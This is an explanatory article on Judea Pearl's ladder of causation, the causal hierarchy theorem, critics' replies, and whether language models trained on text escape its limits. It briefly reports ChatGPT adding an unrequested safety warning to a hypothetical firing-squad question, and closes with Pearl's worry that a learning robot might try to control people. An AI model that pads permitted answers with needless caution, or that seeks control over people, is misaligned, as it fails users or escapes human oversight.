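# Judea Pearl's argument that model-blind machine learning cannot reach causal understanding

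## What did Pearl say machine learning could not do?

Judea Pearl, born in Tel Aviv in 1936, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. A computer can use one to work out how likely one thing is once it has observed others. For example, it can infer that malaria is the most likely explanation when a patient returns from Africa with a fever and body aches. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning", in the words of the citation on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's page *Judea Pearl*.

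In 2018 Pearl argued, in a paper, a popular book and the press, that machine learning had a limit which more data and bigger networks would not remove. Systems that fit patterns in data can learn which things tend to occur together, but they cannot work out what would happen if somebody acted, or what would have happened had somebody acted differently. He concluded that such systems cannot reach human-level intelligence by themselves. People in the field could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had told Communications of the ACM that the revolution Pearl helped lead "literally has changed the very nature of the discipline". Pearl also applied the criticism to his own Bayesian networks, which in their original form represented only associations.

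### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three kinds and ranks them on what he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung, association, covers what seeing X tells us about Y, which he writes P(Y|X). The second, intervention, covers what happens to Y if we set X ourselves, written P(Y|do(X)). The top rung, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened to Y had X been different, given what actually happened.

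Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why* (2018), which Pearl wrote with the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie, explain the rungs with a firing squad. A court may order an execution (CO). If it does, the captain signals (C), and on his signal two riflemen, A and B, both fire. They are obedient and they never miss, so a shot from either one kills the prisoner (D). Four equations hold the whole story:

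C = CO  
A = C  
B = C  
D = A or B

In each equation, what is on the right causes what is on the left. The court's order causes the captain's signal, not the other way around. A structural causal model consists of equations like these and probabilities for whatever they leave to chance. Here, only the court's decision is left to chance. Suppose the court orders the execution one time in ten.

The first question, about association, is whether B fired, given that we see A has fired. A fires only on the captain's signal, so the captain must have signalled and B must have fired too. P(B fires | A fires) is therefore 1, even though A has no influence on B.

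Now suppose A fires without waiting for the captain. Pearl models this intervention by replacing the equation that normally determines A with "A = true" and leaving the other equations alone. The prisoner dies, because D still depends on A. But B still follows the captain, who follows the court, so P(B fires | do(A fires)) is only 0.1. Making A fire therefore leads to a different conclusion about B than seeing him fire, and the do( ) notation marks this difference.

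The counterfactual question is whether the prisoner, who is dead, would be alive had A not fired. We first reason back from his death to infer that somebody fired, so the captain signalled and the court gave the order. We then do the surgery, setting A to false while keeping the inferred court order, and run the equations forward. The captain signals, B fires, and the prisoner dies anyway. If we simply intervened to stop A, knowing nothing else about that morning, the prisoner would die one time in ten. Knowing that he actually died raises that probability to certainty. Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′.

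Suppose next that a reporter logs executions every day without knowing who obeys whom. In each row of the log, the five variables are either all true or all false, so the prisoner lived on every day when A did not fire. A program that fits the log will therefore predict that persuading A not to shoot saves the prisoner. That prediction will be wrong on days when an execution is ordered, because B will still shoot. More rows will not help, because the log would be exactly the same if B simply copied A, and in that case persuading A not to shoot would save the prisoner.

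### The argument of January 2018

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) used the ladder of causation to argue that model-blind machine learning cannot reach causal understanding. He presented the paper as a keynote talk at a conference on web search and data mining in February 2018.

Pearl's argument begins with the rule that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. Anyone who can work out what sales would be had the price been double can also predict what will happen if the shop doubles it, and anyone who can predict the effects of actions can find the associations by leaving the action out. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, illustrate why associations are not enough to predict the effects of actions. They imagine a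 drugstore that lets a learning program set its prices. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste show no correlation with sales, so the program recommends a higher price. Sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies then fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had never had a cheaper shop to go to. The step from interventions to counterfactuals fails for a different reason. A drug trial shows how treated patients fare compared with untreated ones, but nobody can go back and withhold the drug from a patient who has already taken it.

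Pearl's next premise is that the machines learn by adjusting parameters to a stream of observations to optimise a score computed from those observations. If that is all they do, then under the rule, they cannot get past the bottom rung.

Deep learning researchers objected that curve fitting tries to maximise fit, whereas much of the craft of deep learning goes into avoiding overfitting, in which a system learns the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Pearl replied that "the nature of our objective function does not matter", because a system that optimises any property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside the data, is still on rung one. The firing squad example supports him. If we hold back half the reporter's log and test the program on it, those rows are also all true or all false, so a program can score perfectly and still be wrong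 about the rifleman who changes his mind.

Pearl's argument has a condition that shorter versions tended to omit. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie say that deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use only rung-one data and have no causal model. The claim therefore does not apply to systems that have other kinds of data or a causal model. The 2018 paper lists ways of getting rung-two information, including randomised trials, a child's play with the things around it, and planning programs that try out their available actions. The newspaper essay makes an exception for closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019), the published revision of the 2018 paper, adds that the limits do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, which were a large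 part of what people used machine learning for.

### What Pearl proposed instead

Pearl wanted to combine data with a causal model, and he described an inference engine that does this. The user supplies assumptions, usually as a diagram of what influences what, along with a query and data. The engine produces an estimand, which is a formula for computing the answer from the kind of data available. It also produces an estimate, which is the number the formula yields on the actual data, and fit indices, which measure how well the data agree with the assumptions.

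His worked example has a drug X, recovery Y and gender Z. The query is P(Y|do(X)), the effect of giving people the drug. According to the diagram, gender influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, which makes it a confounder, and nothing else influences both. From this the engine derives the estimand:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z=z) P(Z=z)

The estimand is the average of the recovery rates for women and men who took the drug, with each rate weighted by that gender's share of the whole population. In an invented example, half the population are women. Women recover 40% of the time with the drug and 30% without it, while men recover 80% of the time with it and 70% without it. Nine in ten women take the drug, but only one in ten men do. Overall, 44% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 66% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. The estimand gives a recovery rate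 of 60% with the drug, and the same calculation for those who did not take it gives 50%, so the drug helps. The raw comparison misleads because most of the takers were women, who recover less often than men with or without the drug.

A neural network cannot compute the left-hand side directly from the records, because they contain no do( ). The right-hand side contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, and Pearl says deep learning excels at estimating such quantities from sparse data. Deep learning therefore has a large role in his scheme, but the choice of what to adjust for comes from the diagram. Adjusting for every measured variable can mislead. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, reviewing *The Book of Why* in 2019, repeats a case from the book in which X has no effect on Y, but controlling for a third variable makes it look as if there is one.

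The method depends on somebody getting the diagram right. In the drug example, the fit index cannot check the diagram, because a diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out no pattern in the data. If severity of illness also influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, the 60% figure is wrong, and the records will not reveal the error. Pearl warns of "substantial errors" when the true structure differs from the assumed one and the data fit both. For some queries, no estimand exists under the stated assumptions, and the engine should then stop and report failure.

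Pearl lists seven tasks that he thinks need causal models: stating assumptions in a form that others can inspect and test, controlling for confounders, computing counterfactuals, separating direct from indirect effects, adapting to changed environments, recovering from missing data, and discovering causal structure. Adapting to change was the one task machine learning engineers already knew they had trouble with. Suppose a second hospital finds a lower recovery rate among people who take a drug. This could be because more of the takers there are women, or because the pharmacy stores the drug badly. In the first case, the old rates for women and men still hold and only their weights in the average need changing. In the second, the rates themselves are out of date. Both can produce the same drop in the overall rate, so Pearl argues that a shift in an association does not reveal which mechanism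 changed. A causal model represents the mechanisms separately, so an engineer who knows which one changed can replace it and keep the rest.

### "Curve fitting", and a reply from deep learning

Pearl's most widely repeated phrase on the subject comes from a May 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, where he said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting". When the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed, Pearl said he was, because "we did not expect that so many problems could be solved" that way. His complaint was about what came next. He wanted a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer an open scientific question. He expected people to program the first conceptual models of reality into machines in perhaps ten years. After that, he expected machines to postulate their own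 models and refine them against evidence, much as astronomers moved from circles and epicycles to ellipses.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wanted to go straight to that later stage. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) first grant Pearl's central point. If a variable A causes another variable B, one model can learn P(A) and P(B|A) while another learns P(B) and P(A|B). On data from a single, unchanging source, the two models do equally well, so their scores don't show which variable is the cause.

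Then something in the world changes. In Bengio and colleagues' example of rain and umbrellas, a change in the weather alters how often it rains but not what people do when it rains. The model with the right arrow has to relearn only P(A), while the model with the wrong arrow has to relearn everything. If each variable can take N values, the first has to relearn N−1 numbers and the second N²−1, or 9 against 99 when N is 10. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with N at 10, and the model with the right arrow did adapt faster. The gap was widest over the first 10 to 20 new examples and later closed. They then used speed of adaptation as the training signal. The learner holds a probability that A causes B and adjusts it towards whichever model adapts better to the change, without being told what changed. In *Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, slides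 for a Stanford symposium that March, Bengio wrote that standard neural networks normally have the same problem as the model with the wrong arrow, because every parameter plays a part in every relationship, which is close to Pearl's view on robustness.

All of this is consistent with Pearl's rule, because the arrow's direction comes from a change in the source of the data, plus an assumption that such changes affect only one or a few mechanisms at a time. A single body of passive records supplies neither. Pearl himself cites a method he had developed with a colleague, Tian, that treats sudden local shocks as "nature's interventions". The evidence was also slight. The data were synthetic and mostly involved two variables, and the advantage was smaller when the change affected P(B|A) instead of P(A). The two men disagreed mainly about whether people had to write the first causal models by hand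 or networks could start finding them straight away.

### Three claims

Pearl's writing of 2018 moves quickly between three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

One claim is the theorem that data from a lower rung do not, in general, determine the answers to questions on a higher one. Because the limit is in the data, it applies to any learner, and a person with only the execution log could not answer those questions any more than a computer could. Pearl was justified in telling Quanta Magazine that the insufficiency of associations was "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

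Pearl's description of the learning systems of 2018 is an empirical claim, which he hedged slightly by saying that they operated "almost exclusively" in a statistical mode. This seems right for programs that label photographs. It is less convincing for AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human go players. Pearl and Mackenzie attributed AlphaGo's limitations to its working on the first rung, but it had learned partly by playing against itself, making moves and observing what followed.

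Pearl's forecast is that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". The theorem supports this only if one also assumes that future systems will keep learning from passive records alone and that no causal model will form inside them as they do. Pearl's support for the forecast was mostly historical. He says Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky better than the Greeks did, yet the Greeks, with their wild pictures of fiery tubes and turtles, produced Eratosthenes and his measurement of the Earth. This explanation may be right, but it is not a proof. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl grants that he cannot prove his account of how imagination set humans apart, though he can prove the difference between the rungs. The forecast also depends heavily on the meaning of "model-blind", which could describe how a system learns or what it contains after learning. That ambiguity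 began to matter when language models, which learn from text by people who already hold beliefs about causes, started to answer causal questions.

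## Why can data from one rung not answer questions on the next?

Two coins are enough to show why observations can leave the effect of an action open. Suppose coins X and Y each land heads half the time and agree on 80% of tosses. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a long record of tosses looks like this:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 0 | 10% | 40% |

Seeing X land heads makes heads on Y likely: P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.8. But what happens to Y if we place X heads up ourselves?

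The answer depends on why the coins agree. If X causes Y, through some device that makes Y match X four times in five, then P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is also 0.8. If Y causes X instead, placing X by hand does nothing to Y, and the answer is 0.5. The answer is also 0.5 if a hidden third coin affects both, with X always matching it and Y matching it four times in five.

All three arrangements produce exactly the same table, however long the record.

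A lack of correlation is no more reliable a guide to causation, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) show with the example of a drug in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Half of the people who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may be useless. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the drug, none of whom takes it. Giving it to everybody would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The records would be the same in both cases.

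The number of explanations that fit one record grows very fast with the number of variables. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers variables that are always all on or all off, much as in Pearl's execution log. Suppose one variable is a coin toss and each of the others copies exactly one variable. With five variables, 625 different copying arrangements give the same record. With ten there are a billion, and any two differ in the effects of at least one intervention. In another of Emadi's constructions, with 21 variables, a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting all the effects right, however large its sample. Ten experiments would be enough to determine all the effects, provided each gave the exact distribution that results from switching one variable off.

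### From a trial to a patient

Experiments supply what the coin record lacks, but they leave a gap of their own. Take a large randomised trial in which half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may be inert, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half:

| Type of patient | Inert drug | Double-edged drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
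| Dies either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Dies only with the drug | 0% | 50% |

In a trial, half of each arm recovers whether the drug is inert or double-edged, meaning that it saves the patients who would have died without it and kills those who would have survived. The trial results therefore can't determine the probability that a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. That probability is 0 if the drug is inert, because he would have died anyway, and 1 if it is double-edged, because he was one of the people it kills. The difference could decide a lawsuit. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models with this pattern.

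Everything in between is possible too. Let h be the share of all patients who would die with the drug but live without it. Half of all patients die when they take the drug, so the probability that a patient who took it and died would have lived without it is h divided by 0.5. Any h from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the trial results. Enrolling more patients would not narrow this range, because no patient is in both arms.

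*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) puts the point in statistical terms. A trial shows how outcomes are distributed with the treatment and, separately, without it, but many counterfactual questions depend on the joint distribution, which describes which outcomes go together in the same person. In the paper's example, 40% of patients survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. The treatment could be saving 20% and harming nobody, or saving 50% and harming 30%. The average benefit is 20 percentage points in both cases, but a patient deciding whether to take the treatment might feel quite differently about them.

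An added assumption can determine the answer. If the treatment never harms anyone, it must save exactly 20%. In the trial with equal arms, the same assumption means the drug has no effect on anyone, and the dead patient's probability is 0. If we assume instead that a patient's outcome with the drug is statistically independent of the outcome without it, his probability is 0.5. The trial results fit both assumptions equally well.

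### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. In their terms, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that matches that model on the lower rung also matches it on the higher. Perfect lower-rung data would then answer every higher-rung question. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

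In informal statements of the theorem, "almost all" means all except a set of measure zero. Models with a collapse can still exist, but the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models is 0, just as a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly one half.

For any model, the proof constructs a second model with the same observations but different effects of action, so data from rung one can never answer every question on rung two. If the variables are correlated, the second model can remove every arrow between them and let one hidden cause produce the whole pattern. If they are unrelated, it can add an influence that does not show up in the observations, as when the people a drug would help never take it. For rungs two and three, the second model changes what would happen in a small share of cases while keeping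 every experimental result the same.

Experimental data can sometimes answer counterfactual questions. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y always equals X because X causes it. Experiments would show Y following X every time, so we could work out what Y would have been on any past toss if the coin had landed the other way.

Nature may not draw its mechanisms at random, so exact regularities of this kind could be common. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that a collapse from rung three to rung two is also negligible in a different mathematical sense, one directly linked to what statistical tests can verify. It follows that no amount of experimental data could verify that such a collapse has occurred. However often Y has matched X, the data also fit a Y that differs from X once in a billion tosses. The result holds even if the order in which the variables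 occur is known.

The theorem shows only that lower-rung data leave at least one higher-rung question open. The data may still answer other questions and narrow the possible answers to the open ones. In the coin example, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. X lands heads on half the tosses anyway, so setting it to heads changes nothing there, and those tosses contribute 0.4. The other half can contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

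### Maudlin's objection to the third rung

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed *The Book of Why* for Boston Review in 2019, agreed with Pearl that causal conclusions do not come from correlations alone, however large the data set, but he did not accept that counterfactuals form a separate rung. In his example, you are holding a Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around your head. You could let go of the lamp to swat the fly, but you foresee that the lamp would shatter, so you hold on. If you accept that dropping the lamp would break it, and you did not drop it, you are committed to the statement "Had I let go of the lamp it would have shattered". Maudlin concludes that nobody can reach rung two without also being able to handle rung three.

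This is right about the lamp. But a glass lamp that falls on stone breaks practically every time, just as the coin always equals its cause, so what is true of all such lamps is true of this one.

The trial can take the place of the lamp in this argument. Suppose a doctor who knows the trial's results withholds the drug, and the patient dies. If the drug is inert, the patient would have died even with it. If it is double-edged, the patient would have lived with it, because a patient who dies without the drug is one of those it saves. The doctor can accept every causal claim that the trial supports without being committed to either answer. Knowing the effects of an action therefore does not, in general, determine the counterfactuals.

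Maudlin could reply that the doctor is still thinking counterfactually, since she understands the question and knows what would answer it. That seems fair, and it counts against Pearl's suggestion that many animals can reason about causes while only humans and perhaps a few other animals can consider counterfactuals. The theorem concerns what information is enough to answer which questions, so it doesn't support this psychological claim.

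Pearl replied within days in *On Tim Maudlin’s Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He granted that one can phrase an intervention as a counterfactual, but said this is unnecessary. For averages over a population, erasing arrows in a diagram is enough, and a randomised trial can check the result. But do( ) cannot express some counterfactuals. His examples include whether a drug caused Joe's death and whether an employer is guilty of sex discrimination in hiring. The reply depends on the difference between populations and individuals, which is not visible in the lamp example because all the lamps behave alike.

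The boundary between rungs two and three is partly a matter of convention. Pearl's notation can place the average effect of a drug on the people who took it on rung three, because the effect depends on how those people would have done without the drug. But a randomised trial can measure this effect, since chance alone decides who gets the drug and the untreated group can therefore stand in for the treated one. Wu and Wang count it as rung two for this reason. The same reasoning does not extend to whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it, which remains a rung-three question.

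### A network that can represent every causal model

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a large enough network would therefore find the right causal model by itself. Bengio, who had wanted networks to discover causal structure without people having to write it down first, was one of the paper's four authors.

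"The Causal-Neural Connection" defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose random inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for every structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs. It also proves that the hierarchy theorem still applies. A neural causal model that reproduces the observations perfectly can be wrong about interventions, because other neural causal models reproduce the same observations and give different answers.

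In the coin example, one neural causal model computes Y from X, another computes X from Y, and a third computes both from a shared random number. Each can fit the table perfectly, so the fit provides no basis for choosing among them. If training produces one of them, the result depends on the design of the networks or how training started, and it may be wrong.

So the theorem does not rule out any architecture. A network can contain a correct causal model, but there is no general guarantee that it will learn one from rung-one data without further assumptions. Xia and colleagues supply the assumptions as a causal diagram, which restricts what each network may take as input and which variables may share a source of randomness. Their algorithm then checks whether the diagram and the data together determine a single answer and, if so, estimates it.

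### What a diagram adds

Pearl's formula for adjustment shows where the extra information enters. Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of an illness, but 80% of the patients who get a treatment are severe cases. Treated patients recover 40% of the time if severe and 80% of the time if mild. Among the people we see being treated, the recovery rate is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

Adjusting for severity, as Pearl's engine adjusted for gender, gives the recovery rate if we treated everyone:

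0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

If we treated everyone, the overall recovery rate would be the recovery rate among severe cases times their share of patients, plus the same product for mild cases. Those rates and shares are what we would see after intervening, but our records were collected without intervening. We can still use the records if two assumptions hold. The first is that treating people does not change how many are severe, so the shares stay at one half. The second is that, among patients of equal severity, the treated ones do not differ from the rest in anything else that affects recovery. The 40% and 80% from the records are then also the rates we would get by treating everyone.

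Both are claims about rung two, and a diagram represents them by omitting arrows. It has no arrow from treatment to severity, and no variable other than severity has arrows into both treatment and recovery. Pearl and Mackenzie explain the general rule, called the back-door criterion, in *The Book of Why*. It allows adjustment for a set of variables if the treatment affects none of them and if together they block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

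The same records give a different answer if the arrow between severity and treatment is reversed. Suppose the hospital recorded severity a week after treatment, the treatment makes some cases severe, and nothing influences both treatment and recovery. Then 0.48 is the correct answer for doing as well as for seeing. The adjusted figure of 0.60 would be too high, because adjusting for severity leaves out some of the harm the treatment does. A hospital that knows its staff recorded severity before treatment can rule this out, but the table of treatments and recoveries doesn't contain that information.

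Emadi finds that a known causal diagram can supply nearly all the missing information about the effects of interventions. If the chance influences on different variables are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs, only a fixed amount remains to be specified, however many variables there are. With hidden confounders, the missing information can again grow with the number of variables, even if the diagram is known.

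### Reading direction from observations

A program can sometimes find an arrow's direction from passive data and a general assumption about how causes work, so a person does not always have to draw the diagram.

One such assumption is that effects are linear and that the noise, meaning everything else that influences a variable, is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). For example, let X and N each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let Y = X + N, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X is X, and its error is N, which is independent of X. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 and off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, which could not happen if Y caused X linearly with independent noise, so X must be the cause. If X and N were both Gaussian, the two directions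 would look alike.

Ibeling and Icard cite a general result that observations alone are enough to learn any model with linear equations, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders. This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the competing models it considers include nonlinear ones. In the example, Y might instead cause X, with X taking the sign of Y, or either sign at random when Y is 0. That mechanism would produce the same observations, and only the assumption of linearity rules it out.

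Faithfulness is a less specific assumption. Under it, variables that are independent in the data are independent because of the diagram, not because two influences cancel out exactly. If X and Y are independent of each other but each is correlated with Z, then Z cannot be a cause of both, since that would make X and Y correlated. With enough variables, researchers can use patterns like this to recover parts of a diagram. These patterns don't help with the two coins, because all three explanations predict the same single correlation.

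Data from several environments can help too, as in Bengio's simulations, but they do not always show what causes what. Suppose that at a second site X lands heads 90% of the time, while Y still matches X four times in five. On Bengio's assumption that few mechanisms change at once, this counts against Y causing X, because both Y and its link to X would have had to change. But the hidden coin remains possible, because the data would be the same if it landed heads 90% of the time at the second site and X always matched it as before.

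Such methods need an assumption about what stays constant between sites. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a paper about hospital records, states this assumption as "the same biological mechanism at every site" and classifies it as a rung-two claim, because it concerns what would happen to patients if somebody set their underlying condition. The theorem does not restrict where a learner gets such knowledge. It could come from a person's diagram, from experiments, or from text by people who have already done the experiments.

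## What did Pearl say once language models answered causal questions?

By the first half of 2023, OpenAI's language models ChatGPT and GPT-4 were answering questions about causes, actions and what might have been, without being given a causal diagram. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl, his co-author, whether machines were still on the first rung. Pearl said that this had changed. He was impressed and "had to reconsider my proof".

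### The firing squad again

Pearl asked ChatGPT what would have happened to the dead prisoner in the firing squad example if the first rifleman had not shot. It began by warning him that shooting people is dangerous. After some prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner, assuming that he received the signal and acted on it. Eventually it answered that if each soldier always fires on the signal and one shot is enough, the prisoner would still be dead. It also correctly called this overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Pearl gave that answer an A+.

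Pearl was less generous about the same experiment in spring 2024, when he spoke to the podcast host Alex Molak. According to Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl had to keep repeating assumptions that already followed from the story, and he called the experiment "an exercise in prompting".

This is weak evidence in both directions. Pearl knew which answer he wanted and prompted until he got it, so some of the reasoning may have been his. He had also published the story and its solution in his 2000 book *Causality*, which may have been in ChatGPT's training data. On the other hand, ChatGPT's second answer was not much of a mistake, since a soldier might hesitate, and a careful person who had not been told otherwise could have made the same reservation.

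The firing squad has a larger problem as a test of the ladder. The story specifies who obeys whom and what kills the prisoner, which amounts to the four equations in words, so the question contains all the information needed for the counterfactual. A program that gets it wrong has failed to reason with a causal model it was given, but the ladder concerns where a causal model can come from.

### Why text is different

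Pearl attributed ChatGPT's success with causal questions to its training text. He said he had not considered that such text might itself contain causal information, which a program could repeat without seeing the underlying measurements.

In the drugstore example from Pearl's 2018 essay, the sales records do not show why the previous manager changed the price of toothpaste. But the manager might have written a memo explaining that prices went up only when competitors raised theirs. A program that learns to predict the memo's words is still learning associations, but between words that describe a cause. It can therefore pick up a second-rung fact through association, the method of the first rung.

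When asked about the ladder, Pearl told Mackenzie that its restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He later seemed to take this back. In *Turing Award Winner*, an episode of The Peterman Pod, he told the host, Ryan Peterman, that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their input already includes information from the higher rungs.

The two statements are compatible. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to learning from lower-rung data, and text written by doctors and engineers is a different kind of data. The restriction therefore no longer holds for language models trained on such text, and they do not violate the theorem. Pearl gave up the premise that learning machines train on rung-one data, but the mathematics did not change.

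He also overstated his proof. He told Mackenzie it showed that observational studies cannot give "any answer to any causal or counterfactual query". But researchers can use his own adjustment formula to answer such queries from observational records if they supply a diagram.

Some of Pearl's critics had noticed the gap in his argument before he did. Like text, a log of what people knew, what they did and how it turned out can contain information about the effects of actions, and so can a learner's record of its own actions. In 2018 Pearl had allowed for experiments and play, but by his own account he had not thought about reading.

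Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go much further and conclude that GPT-4 "thoroughly disproved" Pearl's critique of AI. They say he considered only reasoning from data and overlooked reasoning from knowledge that people have written down. Their conclusion seems right about his view that learning programs are stuck on the first rung, but it is too strong when applied to his forecast, because a program can answer causal questions and still be far from human-level intelligence.

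Wu and Yu also think that Pearl's causal models are still useful, and that language models could help with the hardest part of using them, which is drawing the diagram. In the social sciences, the data are often too poor for a program to infer the diagram. A language model could propose candidate diagrams or look for flaws in one a researcher has drawn. For serious decisions, Wu and Yu would still have people collect data and do the formal calculation.

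### A salad of rumors

In the 2024 podcast, Molak asked about Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind, who argues that a language model can learn strategies for finding causes by training passively on text, since some of that text describes experiments. Pearl answered that a program that copies somebody's model of the world has learned it from a person who already had it, not from data. When no single author's model matches the question, he said, the program mixes many of them into a "salad of rumors". He added that he did not know how the salad worked.

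Pearl's malaria example, from elsewhere in that conversation, shows what could go wrong. People once blamed the disease on bad air from swamps and later discovered that mosquitoes carry it. Someone who believes the first account should take a mask to the swamp, and someone who believes the second should take a mosquito net. A library contains both accounts, so a program that mixed them carelessly might attribute malaria to mosquitoes and then recommend a mask. It would have taken both statements from human authors, but no author's model would support the combination.

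Still, Pearl's reply does not really address Lampinen's argument. A strategy for finding causes can be applied to questions that no author has answered. A student who learns from a textbook how to run an experiment has also copied the method, but she can still discover things with it. Pearl had come close to saying this in 2023, when he compared language models to pupils whose teachers had learned from books. He thought people were different because they are born with a causal template that they update as they learn. Whether training can produce anything comparable in a language model is a question about what is inside the network, which the source of its data does not settle.

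*Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Zečević, Willig and colleagues, gave the sceptical answer its name. Its subtitle says that language models "may talk causality but are not causal". Wu and Yu cite it for the view that the models merely recite causal knowledge embedded in their training data. They have some sympathy with this view, and compare the models to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. But they also allow that causal inference may itself be a very abstract kind of pattern recognition, in which case reciting causal knowledge would differ less from reasoning about causes.

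One of Pearl's arguments makes the parrot view harder to defend. He was challenged in The Peterman Pod over his old remark that faking intelligence is intelligence, and he stood by it because faking is so hard. Suppose a story has 20 on-off variables, and we can leave each one alone, switch it on or switch it off. That gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible interventions. A faker would need a table with an entry for each, and a new table for the next story, whereas someone who has the causal model needs 20 equations.

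Pearl said language models get around this limit because they "steal from the Internet". But a program can copy only answers that somebody has published, so copying could not explain correct answers about new stories with many variables. If a program kept giving such answers, then by Pearl's own reasoning we would have to stop calling it a fake.

The choice of test stories therefore matters. Pearl told Molak that he dislikes the large benchmarks because nobody knows the right answers on a subject like COVID-19. The firing squad has four variables by his count (presumably he left out the court's order), so he knows what to expect and can change the story to see when the program fails. This is a good reason to use small stories, but they don't have to be famous. Molak mentioned a benchmark by Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and others that generates small stories with known answers for every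 rung, which avoids relying on either famous stories or questions nobody can answer.

### Scaling and the automated scientist

In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a Making Sense interview with Sam Harris released on 16 January 2026, Pearl said that language models were doing a tremendously impressive job but had not brought general AI much closer. Although he had accepted that text can contain causal knowledge, he spoke of "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up".

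Pearl gave the example of hospital data. He said language models learn about treatments from doctors who have already interpreted the patients' records, not from the records themselves. Harris asked why the records couldn't be added too. Pearl replied that the ladder of causation rules this out, because causation does not follow from correlation.

Pearl's position is weakest here. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from more hospital records, but not what a program can learn from more text, for the reason Pearl gave in 2023. Nor does it rule out Harris's suggestion. In the earlier hospital example, the table of treatments and recoveries could not show whether staff recorded severity before or after treatment. A program that had also read the hospital's procedures could have that information, and would then have both the assumptions and the data that Pearl's inference engine requires.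 It might still fail to combine them properly, but the failure would be due to the program rather than to a mathematical barrier.

Pearl gave a better version of the argument in the Peterman Pod interview. He proposed a test in which the system gets raw data, meaning measurements nobody has interpreted, and some experiments to run. It has to act as an automated scientist and report what it finds about, say, patients, smoking and cancer. He thought today's language models could not do this without access to the articles on the internet. He pointed out that a baby learns which toys make a noise without reading anything, by playing with them in the crib.

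He had described to Molak how such a scientist might work. It starts with a model in which going to the swamp leads to malaria, then makes a small change, such as adding a possible cause between the swamp and the disease that one could perhaps intervene on. Each candidate gives the scientist an experiment to try. But it helps to know that mosquitoes bite and that germs cause disease if the scientist is to think of mosquitoes before grass. Human scientists learned much of this from other people, so a machine working without any human writing would face a harder task than they did. That makes the test a demanding standard for general intelligence, though it does separate discovery from repetition.

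Peterman asked whether a fleet of robots could fill the gap by running experiments and feeding the results back into a language model. Pearl said "Sure", but added that he wanted to know how people do it. He gave a similar answer about a robot that plays like a baby, and worried that it would succeed and try to control people as part of its environment. So he does not think a language model is a dead end once it can experiment.

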